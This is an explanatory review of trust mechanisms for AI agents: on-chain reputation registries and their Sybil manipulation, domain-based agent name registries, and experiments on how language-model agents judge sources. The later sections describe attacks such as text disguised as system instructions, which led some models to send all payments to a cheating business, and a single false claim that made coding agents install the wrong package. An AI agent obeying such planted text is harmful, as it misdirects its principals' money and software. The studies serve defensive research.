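- The validation registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who runs the same job again.

The first design let clients rate an agent only if the agent had authorised them when it accepted their task. A later draft, contained in Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. *ERC-8004* warns that authorisation only partly prevents spam, since Sybil attacks remain possible. A dishonest agent can authorise fake clients of its own. The contracts now in use have neither the authorisation rule nor the limit on scores.

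For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every agent registration and rating on Ethereum and two similar blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed any service. Registering in bulk was easy, and on Ethereum 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total there.

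The ratings were no more informative. Clients can attach any label to a number, and the registry doesn't define scales, so some used "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 recorded revenue. The built-in summary takes a plain average of whatever the caller selects. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

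Limiting scores to 100 would stop such extreme values but not the manipulation. To raise an average from m to a target τ, an attacker who can give at most 100 needs

k = n (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

extra ratings, rounded up, where n is the number of existing ones. Most agents have so few ratings that k is tiny. Among agents with scores that seemed to use a 100-point scale, the median one needed a single extra rating to reach 90. The typical fee for that rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. At the price on Base, the 458 fake reports in the earlier example would cost about $1.24. They wouldn't even require 458 accounts, since one reviewer there had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

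Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents there normally use.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated fakes by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account and flagging groups with the same funder. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB and 90.6% on Base. Sharing a funder is suspicious but doesn't prove that one person owns the accounts, because an exchange or an app can fund many unrelated users. The suspicion is stronger for the largest groups, whose accounts moved through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels.

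Without the flagged ratings, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum would have no ratings left, compared with 77.9% on BNB and 86.8% on Base. Among agents that would still have ratings, the flagged ratings had typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB. Much of this activity therefore looks more like automated filler than a campaign to promote particular agents.

Nobody has shown that these ratings led to large losses. The median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in payments that the researchers could confidently attribute to it, so there was little to steal. An attacker would have far more reason to spend a few dollars on favorable ratings if a $50,000 invoice were at stake.

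As a defence, the standard requires a client to name the reviewers whose ratings should count before it can get a summary. The standard's designers expect specialised services to work out which reviewers are reliable. The list of reviewers would then be the root of trust. Xiong and colleagues found that this layer of services did not yet exist. Identifying reliable reviewers also reduces clients' privacy, because the ratings are public and anyone can link a client's dealings with an agent across sessions, as *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out.

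The validation registry might eventually provide better evidence than opinions, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on any of the three blockchains. Registrations have kept growing quickly anyway. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that there were more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchains by October.

### Making fake identities less useful

The simplest defence is to charge for each identity and limit how often it can rate the same service. If an attacker needs 458 fakes to steal $50,000, each identity has to cost more than $109 to make the theft unprofitable. Honest newcomers would have to pay this too. The attacker could also use the same fakes against several victims, so even $109 may be too little.

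Deposits are easier on honest participants, who get their money back. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers put up a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their rating. Someone has to decide these disputes, though, and everyone has to trust that judge too. Xiong and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to reviewers who have made larger payments. Payment volume is harder to fake than a written review, but two accounts with the same owner can send the same money back and forth many times and lose only the fees.

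Verifying legal identity addresses the problem more directly. Setting up several companies takes a fraudster longer than creating several thousand accounts, and it leaves records that a court can use. DTI runs a registry that confirms who operates a service and reviews its privacy policy and security credentials. Other software can look up the result automatically. DTI argues that blockchains failed to replace this kind of institution with code. DTI has an interest in that conclusion, but the measurements of ERC-8004 support it so far. Verification also costs money, takes time and excludes people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

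The remaining defence, which follows from Cheng and Friedman's work, is for each agent to measure trust from its own position. *ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) proposes a version of PGP's web of trust for agents in which the operator names a "gatekeeper" to start from. The software accepts a stranger only if it can follow a chain of endorsements from the gatekeeper and every link is strong enough. Unlike GnuPG, it doesn't add up several weak endorsements, so fake identities gain nothing by vouching together. But one careless endorser can still let an impostor in. Endorsements are also attached to a name that its owner can transfer, so a fraudster could take over a respected name along with its endorsements. Bryan recommends that endorsements for high-stakes uses expire after at most 90 days.

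AgentValve, a system by Zhang and colleagues, attaches a sum of money to each link of trust between agents. An agent can pay a stranger only if the chains of links between them can carry the full amount. Suppose honest agents have extended trust to a fraudster's group through only two links, each worth $10. The fraudster can create thousands of fake identities that claim to trust each other with $1,000, but every payment from an honest agent still has to cross one of the two links, so honest agents risk at most $20 in total.

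The system enforces this limit by reserving the amount of each payment on every link. If the buyer is satisfied, the amount becomes available again. If not, the links lose it permanently, so the fraudster can't use the same trust twice. A malicious buyer could abuse this by paying honest sellers and then complaining, to destroy trust between honest agents. To make this expensive, the system limits chain length. With chains of at most four links, for example, each dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most three dollars' worth of trust between them.

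In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit. The tests used a network built from real Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. The guarantee also assumes that a group of accounts called TrustRoots, which provide the first links, are honest. They play the same role as p in EigenTrust. A new seller can buy its first link from one of them.

AgentValve limits losses from fraud without identifying who is dishonest. The payment agent could pay the $50,000 invoice only if chains of trust worth at least $50,000 connected it to the supplier. A real supplier that had just joined would probably not have them, so the system would refuse the payment. A fraudster who had behaved well long enough to earn that much trust could still take the money once.

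## Name registries for AI agents

A name registry lists agents and ties each one to a domain, so that strangers can look up an agent before dealing with it. Several groups proposed such registries in 2025 and 2026, mostly building on the DNS. The main example here is the Agent Name Service (ANS), which began at GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names. On 10 November 2026 it became a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. The $50,000 invoice comes from an ANS draft of April 2026, so it is a fair test of the design.

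### How an agent registers

Suppose the supplier wants to register its invoicing agent at invoices.supplier.com. In the draft by Courtney and colleagues, this takes five steps:

1. The supplier sends a registration authority the domain name, a version number such as 1.0.0, at least one address where the agent accepts requests, and a public key. The private key stays with the supplier.
2. The registration authority checks that the supplier controls the domain, using the same kind of challenge as a certificate authority.
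3. The supplier gets two certificates. An ordinary certificate authority issues the server certificate, which carries the domain name. A private authority, which the registration authority may run itself, issues the identity certificate. This one carries the agent's versioned name, ans://v1.0.0.invoices.supplier.com.
4. The registration authority signs a record of the registration and submits it to a transparency log. The record includes the versioned name, hashes of both certificates and the time. The draft calls this step the "point of no return", because nobody can edit the entry afterwards.
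5. The supplier publishes a set of DNS records that the registration authority has written for it. One holds a hash of the server certificate, and another links to the log entry.

Public authorities can't issue the identity certificate because the Baseline Requirements forbid names of this form in website certificates. The private authority has its own root, which the payment agent's software must install before it can check that authority's signatures. With this arrangement, agents can identify themselves when they call a service. Client certificates from public authorities used to serve this purpose, but those authorities are now withdrawing them. When the payment agent connects, it presents its identity certificate and the invoicing agent presents its server certificate. The payment agent then looks up the log entry to see which version the supplier declared.

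Every change to the agent's software or capabilities, even a one-line fix, requires a new version number, a new identity certificate and a new log entry. A developer toolkit is meant to reduce this to one command. If a release goes wrong, the supplier registers the older code again under a new version number and revokes the faulty version. The domain stays the same, so customers don't have to learn a new address.

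The registration authority can store a hash of the agent's published description, but it doesn't receive the code or the model. A log entry therefore proves only that someone who controlled the domain declared a given version at a given time. If the supplier replaces the model and keeps the old version number, the certificates and the log entry remain valid.

Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's "software matches its registered version". The April draft doesn't support that claim, because it lists proof of the running code as future work, possibly using protected hardware that signs a statement about the program it is running. The project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, shows a check confirming that the identity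 belongs to a domain, the registration is current, and the other side holds the right key, but the check doesn't cover the code.

### The monitor

After registration, an integrity monitor fetches the agent's live DNS records and published descriptions, hashes the descriptions and compares the results with the log. It would detect a DNS record that someone had changed to point to a malicious description, but not a new model behind an unchanged description.

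Monitors publish signed reports but can't revoke anything. The registration authority must not act on a report from only one monitor. Once enough monitors agree, the authority checks the evidence again and can then suppress the agent, so that search services stop listing it. The supplier can reverse suppression by fixing the problem, whereas revocation is permanent. These rules protect the supplier from a rival that sets up a fake monitor, but they also slow the response. The draft aims to detect DNS changes within 24 hours, and the attackers in the September 2026 hijacks needed far less time than that.

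Sine gives an example that is harder to detect, in which a supplier buys the agent that a customer uses to compare suppliers, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it towards the supplier's own products. The monitor also tracks the domain's ownership record, so it might detect a change of owner. But if the supplier buys the whole company that runs the agent, the registered owner may stay the same.

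### What Bronze, Silver and Gold prove

The payment agent can check a service at three levels. Each level includes the checks of the one before.

| Level | Added check | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Ordinary certificate check | A certificate authority accepted that someone controlled this domain |
| Silver | The certificate's hash matches a signed DNS record (DANE) | Whoever controls the domain's signed DNS records chose this certificate |
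| Gold | The certificate matches a current entry in the transparency log | A registration authority recorded this version and certificate for this domain |

Levels such as Bronze describe what the client checked, not a quality the service has earned, so two clients can reach different levels with the same agent. Any website with a valid certificate passes Bronze, even if the agent isn't in ANS.

To reach Gold, the payment agent follows the link in the DNS to the log entry and checks the registration authority's signature on the entry. It then checks the inclusion proof and the log's signature on the checkpoint. Last, it confirms that the log's latest entry for the supplier's agent shows it as active, because an inclusion proof stays valid after the supplier revokes the agent.

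The higher levels are not always available. Silver needs DNSSEC, the signature system for DNS records, but a domain can register without it. In that case the client falls back to the ordinary certificate check. If the client can't reach the log, it falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. An attacker who controls the connection may be able to block the log, a weakness similar to that of online revocation checks. An operator can avoid the problem by refusing large payments below Gold.

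The supplier can also attach a receipt, a signed proof that its registration is in the log, which the payment agent can check without contacting the log. GoDaddy's *ans* (2026), the documentation for the company's open-source version, also describes a signed status token that expires after an hour. With both, the payment agent can confirm the registration and learn of a revocation within about an hour, even if the log is unreachable.

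### Running the invoice through the checks

An agent can pass all three checks and still be the wrong one to pay. The table covers only the case where the genuine supplier uses DNSSEC and has registered its agent properly.

| Who or what is behind the invoice | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor with a registered look-alike domain | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A forger with a guessed or stolen certificate authority key | Pass | Fail | Fail |
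| A hijacker who controls the supplier's domain | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The supplier, after an undeclared change of model | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The supplier, billing for goods it never shipped | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Courtney and colleagues set out to solve the problem in the first row. The impostor controls the look-alike domain, so it can sign the domain's DNS records and register an agent. ANS would reliably show the payment agent that the look-alike domain has a registered invoicing agent, but not whether the domain belongs to the supplier.

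It could help if the supplier uses a server certificate that names a verified company or includes its Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a standard code for organisations, though both are optional. LEIs are public, so an impostor could copy the supplier's code unless somebody checks it. The draft mentions a separate check of the organisation "when applicable" but doesn't include it in the three levels. If a contract lists the supplier's domain, comparing the names is simpler and doesn't require ANS.

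ANS does better in the second row. A payment agent checking at Silver would have rejected a certificate forged with one of eMudhra's weak keys, because the certificate's hash wouldn't have matched the one in the DNS. This is an advantage over relying on certificate authorities alone, but DANE provides it without an agent registry.

Courtney and colleagues leave conduct, the last row, to outside auditors and to "trust index" services that would score agents on payments and disputes. Those scores would face the same problems with fake identities as other reputation systems. They would also accumulate under the supplier's domain name, so someone who hijacked the domain could use the supplier's good record until the hijacking was noticed.

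### Three checks with one starting point

The draft describes the three checks as independent because each uses a different channel: certificate authorities, the DNS and the log. This is true for some attacks. A forged certificate doesn't change the supplier's DNS records, and stealing the log's key doesn't give an attacker a website certificate.

But all three begin with control of the domain. An attacker who has taken over the supplier's country-domain registry, for example, can get a certificate, which is enough for Bronze, and can probably replace the signed DNS records, which is enough for Silver. The attacker then answers the registration authority's own challenge, and the log accepts the attacker's agent as a new version of the supplier's.

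A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of defeating each check separately. If the checks are independent, the chance of defeating all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. Now let h be the chance that the attacker gains control of the domain and passes everything. The total is

h + (1 − h) × 0.01³

If h is only 0.1%, the total is also about 0.1%, almost all of it from h, so improving the individual checks would hardly change it. These numbers are illustrative, but the same is true whenever h is much larger than the chance of three separate failures.

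One of the draft's rules could make a domain hijack worse. If a different operator registers a version for a domain that already has an active agent, the registration authority must revoke the earlier registration. This makes sense when someone sells a domain, but in a hijack the authority would revoke the real supplier's registration and leave the attacker's active.

The log would at least let anyone see that the supplier's registration ended on Tuesday and that a new operator appeared the same day. A payment agent that reads the whole history could refuse to send $50,000 to an agent whose operator changed so recently, or wait until someone had phoned the supplier. The three levels don't include such a rule, so the payment agent's operator would have to add it. The rule would fail if the hijacker had stolen the supplier's account with the registration authority, because the log would then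 show no change of operator.

### When one company runs the registry and the log

The registration authority decides what goes into the log, and the log's operator maintains it. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that the same company may do both jobs. They write that this company, if compromised, could forge registrations "with no independent check".

The main proposed safeguard is to anchor the log outside the company. The operator regularly publishes the log's root hash on a public ledger that neither it nor the registration authority controls. This exposes any later change to old entries, and the ledger's timestamp prevents the operator from backdating new ones. But anchoring doesn't stop the company from adding a false registration today, because the ledger would record the root that includes it like any other.

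The second answer is federation, in which an agent registers with one company and another company runs the log. A dishonest registration authority would then need the log operator's help to hide what it had done. It could still register a false agent without help, because the log checks the registration authority's signature but doesn't repeat the domain check. Each entry also records which registration server handled it. If a server were broken into, auditors could use this record, which DigiNotar's investigators lacked, to find every entry that server had handled.

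Federation is still a plan. The April draft describes a future system of several competing registration authorities, supervised by a body like the CA/Browser Forum, but leaves the details for later. The registry and log may also be less separate than they look, because one company can sell the domain, host its DNS, issue its certificate and register its agent. GoDaddy already does the first three. A serious break-in at such a company could defeat all three levels at once, even if someone else ran the log.

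### DNSid, DNS-AID and a root-governed design

DNSid does less than ANS. An agent's owner publishes a signed text record in the DNS that names the accountable organisation and points to the agent's keys, current status and history. *DNSid* (2026), an Internet-Draft, describes this as the "smallest viable surface area" and leaves permissions and the monitoring of behaviour to other systems. The history is kept in an append-only log, but the design doesn't require a particular one. If something goes wrong, others can use the record to find out who is responsible for the agent. The records still depend on the domain, so someone who hijacked it could probably publish new ones.

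Innovation Labs, a division of the domain registry company Identity Digital, developed DNSid. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, joined its advisory council in July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*. Identity Digital spun the work out as a company called Known in September, according to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*.

DNS-AID is mainly a way to find agents. A domain owner publishes records that list its agents, their addresses and the protocols they use, and DNSSEC protects the records from tampering. The networking company Infoblox developed DNS-AID, and the Linux Foundation took it over in May 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). Cloudflare and GoDaddy are among the project's first members. DNS-AID has no central registry, so nobody vets agents or can refuse to list them. It now overlaps with ANS, whose main DNS records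 use the DNS-AID format, with one additional record for the link to the log (Rudra, 2026, *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*).

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single institution, the "Agent Root", that approves registries, publishes the list of approved ones and announces removals. Most of the team works at CNNIC, which runs China's .cn domain, or at Alibaba Cloud. An approved registry adds its own ending to an agent's existing name, so an agent from abc.com gets the name abc.com.atiagent.cn. Search services called resolvers collect the registries' data and leave out agents that have expired or lost their approval.

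This gives the Agent Root much the same power as browser makers have over certificate authorities. It can quickly cut off a corrupt registry, with the decision reaching every resolver, but it could also cut off an honest one for commercial or political reasons. Agents would also depend on their registry, since it controls the DNS records under its own ending. In tests, the prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 searches a second, which shows the design can be fast but not that it can resist a dishonest registry.

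| Design | Root of trust | Who runs it | What goes in a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | Public certificate authorities, the DNSSEC root, a private authority's root and the log's key | Competing registration authorities and log operators, in the long run | Registrations, renewals and revocations |
| DNSid | The DNS and the owner's signing key | Each owner, for its own agents | Each agent's history |
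| DNS-AID | The DNSSEC root | Each domain owner | No log required |
| Agent Root | The list of approved registries, along with certificate authorities | One root operator and the registries it approves | Registrations, certificate hashes and status changes |

The root-governed design also checks certificates, the log and DNS records, but the log is its middle level and DANE its highest. All three levels still depend on the registry having checked the original identity correctly. For an agent with a domain name, that identity check is again a domain check.

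### Whether the records fit in the DNS

A DNS answer usually travels in a single packet, but one larger than about 1,232 bytes may be split up or need a slower connection. Some engineers have therefore questioned whether the DNS has room for descriptions of agents. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) uses data from existing services to address this question. Its four authors all work at Verisign, which runs the .com registry.

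They took 119,757 web addresses from a public directory of programming interfaces and found that 90% were no longer than 108 bytes. They also analysed the source code of 62,739 entries in a collection of MCP servers. Only 13,607 of these, or 21.7%, had tools that their software could detect. Among those, 90% had at most 19 tools, and 90% of the servers' tool names would fit in 323 characters per server. To be cautious, the researchers allowed for 19 tools with 26-character names, or 494 characters. They then added up the parts of an answer:

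| Part of the answer | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Address | 108 |
| Tool names | 494 |
| Protocol name | 7 |
| DNSSEC signature | 296 |
| Certificate hash | 35 |
| Other DNS fields | 86 |
| **Total** | **1,026** |

That is 83% of the limit, so a typical description should fit in one answer. It leaves room for about 700 characters of tool names. Servers at the 95th percentile need 572 characters and those at the 99th need 1,918, so between 1% and 5% of the servers with detectable tools would need a larger answer, if the other parts stayed the same size. The DNS can send larger answers over a slower connection.

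The study used ordinary web services and tool servers because the researchers had little data on real agents. It measured only the size of the records and did not check whether their contents were true. ANS and DNS-AID both spread their information over several records and outside files, and each extra lookup adds delay. *AIDISCA/AIINDEX DNS Records* (2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes a new kind of DNS record that would combine an agent's capabilities, protocol and certificate.

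### How far ANS has got

Eleven organisations backed ANS at its launch as a Linux Foundation project. The foundation called the specification "now formalized" in its announcement, but the project's website still lists the published documents as drafts under active development. According to *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), a machine-written news summary from Le Fil IA, there are seven documents, all numbered 0.1.0 or 0.2.0. A GoDaddy employee proposed changing their status to "Active" on 16 November, but the project had not accepted the change by 19 November.

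The software has improved faster than the documents. CircleID reports that in June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that the reference code used mock cryptography for demonstration. That criticism doesn't apply to the newer code GoDaddy had published by mid-June. Its documentation describes a working Merkle tree log, signed receipts and a program that verifies them offline.

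The domain check was less complete. In its default setup for local testing, GoDaddy's code accepted any DNS records, and a real DNS challenge was still on the list of work for volunteers. Someone who ran the code unchanged could therefore get a cryptographically valid receipt for a domain nobody had checked. This is normal for a demonstration, and the gap may have closed since June. But the payment agent can't tell from a valid receipt how carefully the registration authority made its checks.

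Early uses of ANS mostly connect it to other directories. AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, can check ANS identities in its directory of agents, and a search tool called ANS Finder supports a separate standard for finding agents. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* describes a public search site that the company runs. None of this shows how many companies rely on ANS when they send money.

GoDaddy still has the most influence over the project. Its employees hold three of the five seats on the steering committee, Rudra reports. The other two belong to Ken Huang of DistributedApps.ai, a co-author of the April draft, and Michael Kantor of Hashgraph Online. The committee must hold an election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats.

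### Who profits

The title of CircleID's article, *Every Agent Needs a Name, and the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It*, suggests that the industry has a commercial motive. That charge is understandable, since GoDaddy sells domains, and Identity Digital and Verisign run domain registries. 蕃新聞's *Linux 基金會推 AI 代理身分標準 攜手 11 家科技巨頭防偽冒* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, names nine of the eleven ANS backers. At least five of them sell domains, DNS services or certificates: GoDaddy, Radix, Infoblox, Cloudflare and DigiCert.

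Sine answers that the alternative would be worse. Without a shared system, each large platform would build its own, and its agents would work best with its preferred merchants and payment providers. The DNS already exists, works everywhere and doesn't belong to one company. Slides from a March 2026 workshop of the ITU (2026), the United Nations telecommunications agency, make a similar case for DNS-AID. They warn that the alternative might be commercial agent registries, where less reputable agents could pay for placement.

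This is a good argument for using domain names, and the cost to an established supplier should be small. A company that owns supplier.com can put its agent at invoices.supplier.com without buying another domain. But the argument doesn't by itself justify paying a registration authority to record every version of an agent. The ANS draft leaves fees and disputes over names to a future document. Under the draft, agents would also get a higher identity score for using certificates that name a verified company. These certificates cost more than ordinary ones, and some of the backers sell them.

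The companies' interests also affect which problems they are likely to solve. A registrar earns a fee on both the supplier's domain and the impostor's look-alike. Checking who buys names that closely resemble existing businesses' names could make the impersonation in the first row of the invoice table much less common, but it would cost the registrar money and turn away customers. ANS does not require this check.

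## How language models judge sources in practice

If neither a certificate nor a registry rules out the look-alike domain, the last check is often the language model, which reads the service's text and decides whether to buy, install or pay. In experiments since 2024, researchers have changed one feature of that text at a time and counted how often the model's choice changed. Models respond strongly to several features that a dishonest service can easily produce, such as well-chosen wording, a quick reply or a slightly better rating.

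### Relevance counts for more than references

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) studied how language models answer disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers used Google to find web pages on both sides and took a passage from each. They gave a model two opposing passages and asked for a yes or no answer. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supported. They tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models, including Meta's Llama 2, for which they used 2,208 passages about 238 questions.

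Passages that closely matched the question tended to win, except with GPT-4. When the researchers added scientific references to a passage or made its tone more objective, the change either had little effect or made the passage less convincing. But a passage won substantially more often when they added an opening sentence stating that it was about the question, although this added no evidence.

The models also rated how convincing single passages were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings hardly predicted which passages won, so an operator may not learn much about an agent's judgement by asking the agent about it.

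All five models are long out of date. The passages also came without web addresses or dates, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would believe one publisher over another.

### Famous names and stated credentials

In a later experiment, Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) tested whether publishers' names affect models' judgments. They gave twelve mostly small models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. If a model kept choosing the same outlet, the name must have been the reason. They did the same with research papers and online shops.

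The larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed with one another. Many preferences were sensible. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health topics but only 19% of the time on computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries.

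The names also mattered with real articles. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event, and had models choose one article for each. When they swapped the outlets' names between articles, the models' choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce this bias and sometimes increased it.

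Preferring a respected name helps only if the name is genuine. The models tended to treat an outlet's web address and social media accounts like its name if the text looked similar. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. These were all real identities, but Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit the same habit. A fake domain that differs from a supplier's real one by a hyphen might well benefit from the supplier's reputation.

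The researchers also hid the sources' names and showed only their credentials. Models consistently preferred journals with a higher H5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Some models favoured news sources with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. Stating an outlet's age in years affected the models' preferences differently from stating the year it was founded, though the information is the same.

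### Position, badges and ratings

An agent can't judge an unfamiliar seller by its name, so it has to judge the offer. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 versions of the page with random positions, badges, prices and ratings. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each chose one product per page.

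To separate the effects, the researchers gave each product a score U, which adds up the contributions of its position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews. The probability that the agent chooses product j is

P(j) = e^U(j) / (e^U(1) + e^U(2) + … + e^U(8))

For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score and a place in the second column adds 0.557, compared with the bottom right corner. Moving a product from that corner to the second column of the top row therefore raises its score, U, by 1.781 and multiplies its selection weight, e^U, by about 5.9. If the eight products are otherwise identical, its chance of selection rises from 4.5% to 27%. GPT-4.1 also favoured the top row but strongly preferred the first column.

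The next table shows how other changes affect a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents were right to discount advertising, and it is reasonable to give some weight to ratings and a shop's own recommendation. But their sensitivity to ratings makes fake reviews profitable. A seller with 100 reviews averaging 4.5 stars needs only 25 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.6. Based on the table, that 0.1-star rise would double the product's sales with GPT-4.1, without counting the benefit of having more reviews.

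Position still mattered when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, and when the researchers told them to ignore it. Khan and colleagues also had difficulty getting agents to ignore outlets' names. Operators apparently have more success telling an agent what to prioritize than telling it what to ignore. In their test with real Amazon offers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest one 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price.

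Test results may also become outdated quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top row.

Sellers can take advantage of this without lying. Allouah and colleagues instructed a second model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points.

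### Agents that take the first offer

Agents also deal with other companies' agents, which, unlike shopping pages, can reply to them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market of the same name, where customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The researchers ran it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, using models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

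Every model tested for first-offer bias showed it strongly, accepting the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. The third offer rarely won. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time under some conditions. In such a market, a business gains more from replying quickly than from improving its prices or quality. This helps fraudsters, whose agents can reply at once because they have no stock to check.

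The order of search results, by contrast, hardly affected the stronger models. This seems to contradict the shopping experiment, which found large position effects for GPT-4.1, a model both studies tested. A likely explanation is that the marketplace agents contacted businesses before choosing, so the order of the replies mattered more than the order of the search results.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

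Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions, using tricks such as invented awards, fabricated reviews, scare stories about competitors and text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the most aggressive fake instructions. Fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all payments to the cheating business. The two small models also paid more to businesses with invented awards and reviews.

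The improvement from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is encouraging, but these tricks were crude, and a careful fraudster would write more ordinary descriptions. Some of the descriptions tested were partly in capital letters and warned of food poisoning or FBI investigations.

### One false sentence about a competitor

Before choosing a tool, an agent reads its description, which usually comes from whoever offers the tool. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested what a publisher can achieve by putting a single false statement in that description, with no instructions and nothing hidden.

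A coding agent had to choose between two software packages that did the same job. In one pair, the first package's latest release was 14 months newer than the second's, and it had 69 times as many weekly downloads. The second package's description included a false claim that the first was no longer under active development and that the second was its maintained successor. The agent installed the second package and gave this claim as its reason.

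Such claims misled Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in all 90 trials and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in 66 of 90. Without the false sentence, neither made a mistake in 180 trials. The researchers then required models to call an installation tool instead of only naming their choice. GPT-5.5 never tried to install the wrong package in 72 trials, but Claude Opus 5 did in 43 of 72 (60%). Across 13 other models, the attack worked in 50.7% of decisions, with rates ranging from zero to almost 100%. Operators can't assume that a newer or larger model will resist the attack.

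Even with a clear rule, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the wrong package in 45 of 72 trials. The researchers had told it to choose the package with the more recent date in its release field, unless the registry listed that package as deprecated. In one reply, the model quoted both dates correctly but still followed the false claim.

The attack was weaker when the agent could check the claim against a number that confirmed or refuted it. In a shopping test, gpt-oss-120b changed only 4 of 59 choices in response to false claims that challenged the meaning of a displayed star rating. In another set of shopping tasks, the same model changed its choice in 39 of 75 cases when falsely told that the cheaper product had been discontinued, which nothing on the page could confirm or refute. A supplier's message that its old bank account has closed is also hard to check from the message alone.

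### Whether models use proof of identity

Louck and colleagues also attached the publisher's valid digital signature to the dishonest package. The attack succeeded in 69 of 72 trials with the signature and in all 72 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 36 of the 72 trials with the signature, the model cited it as a reason to believe the claim, although it proved only that the publisher had written the description.

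This matters for how the payment agent's software words the results of a check. If the software reports a "verified signature" on an invoice, the model may treat the invoice as if someone had verified its contents. A more careful message would identify the key that signed the invoice and indicate whether that key belongs to a known supplier.

Labeling a source as untrusted reduces its influence on a model's decisions but doesn't eliminate it. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave open models 450 tasks, such as choosing the right tool or the right recipient for an email. They added a statement to each task and changed only the label on its source, from trusted to untrusted. Under the task rules, statements from untrusted sources were not supposed to affect the decision.

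Changing the statement's label changed what the model did in 5.4% of cases when the statement pointed to a wrong action, and in 1.7% when it supported the right one. The researchers also measured each model's support for the right action by adding up the log-odds of the words that described it. A misleading statement reduced this score by 2.08 when labeled "trusted" and by 1.10 when labeled "untrusted". The "untrusted" label therefore removed only about half of the statement's influence, when it should have removed all of it.

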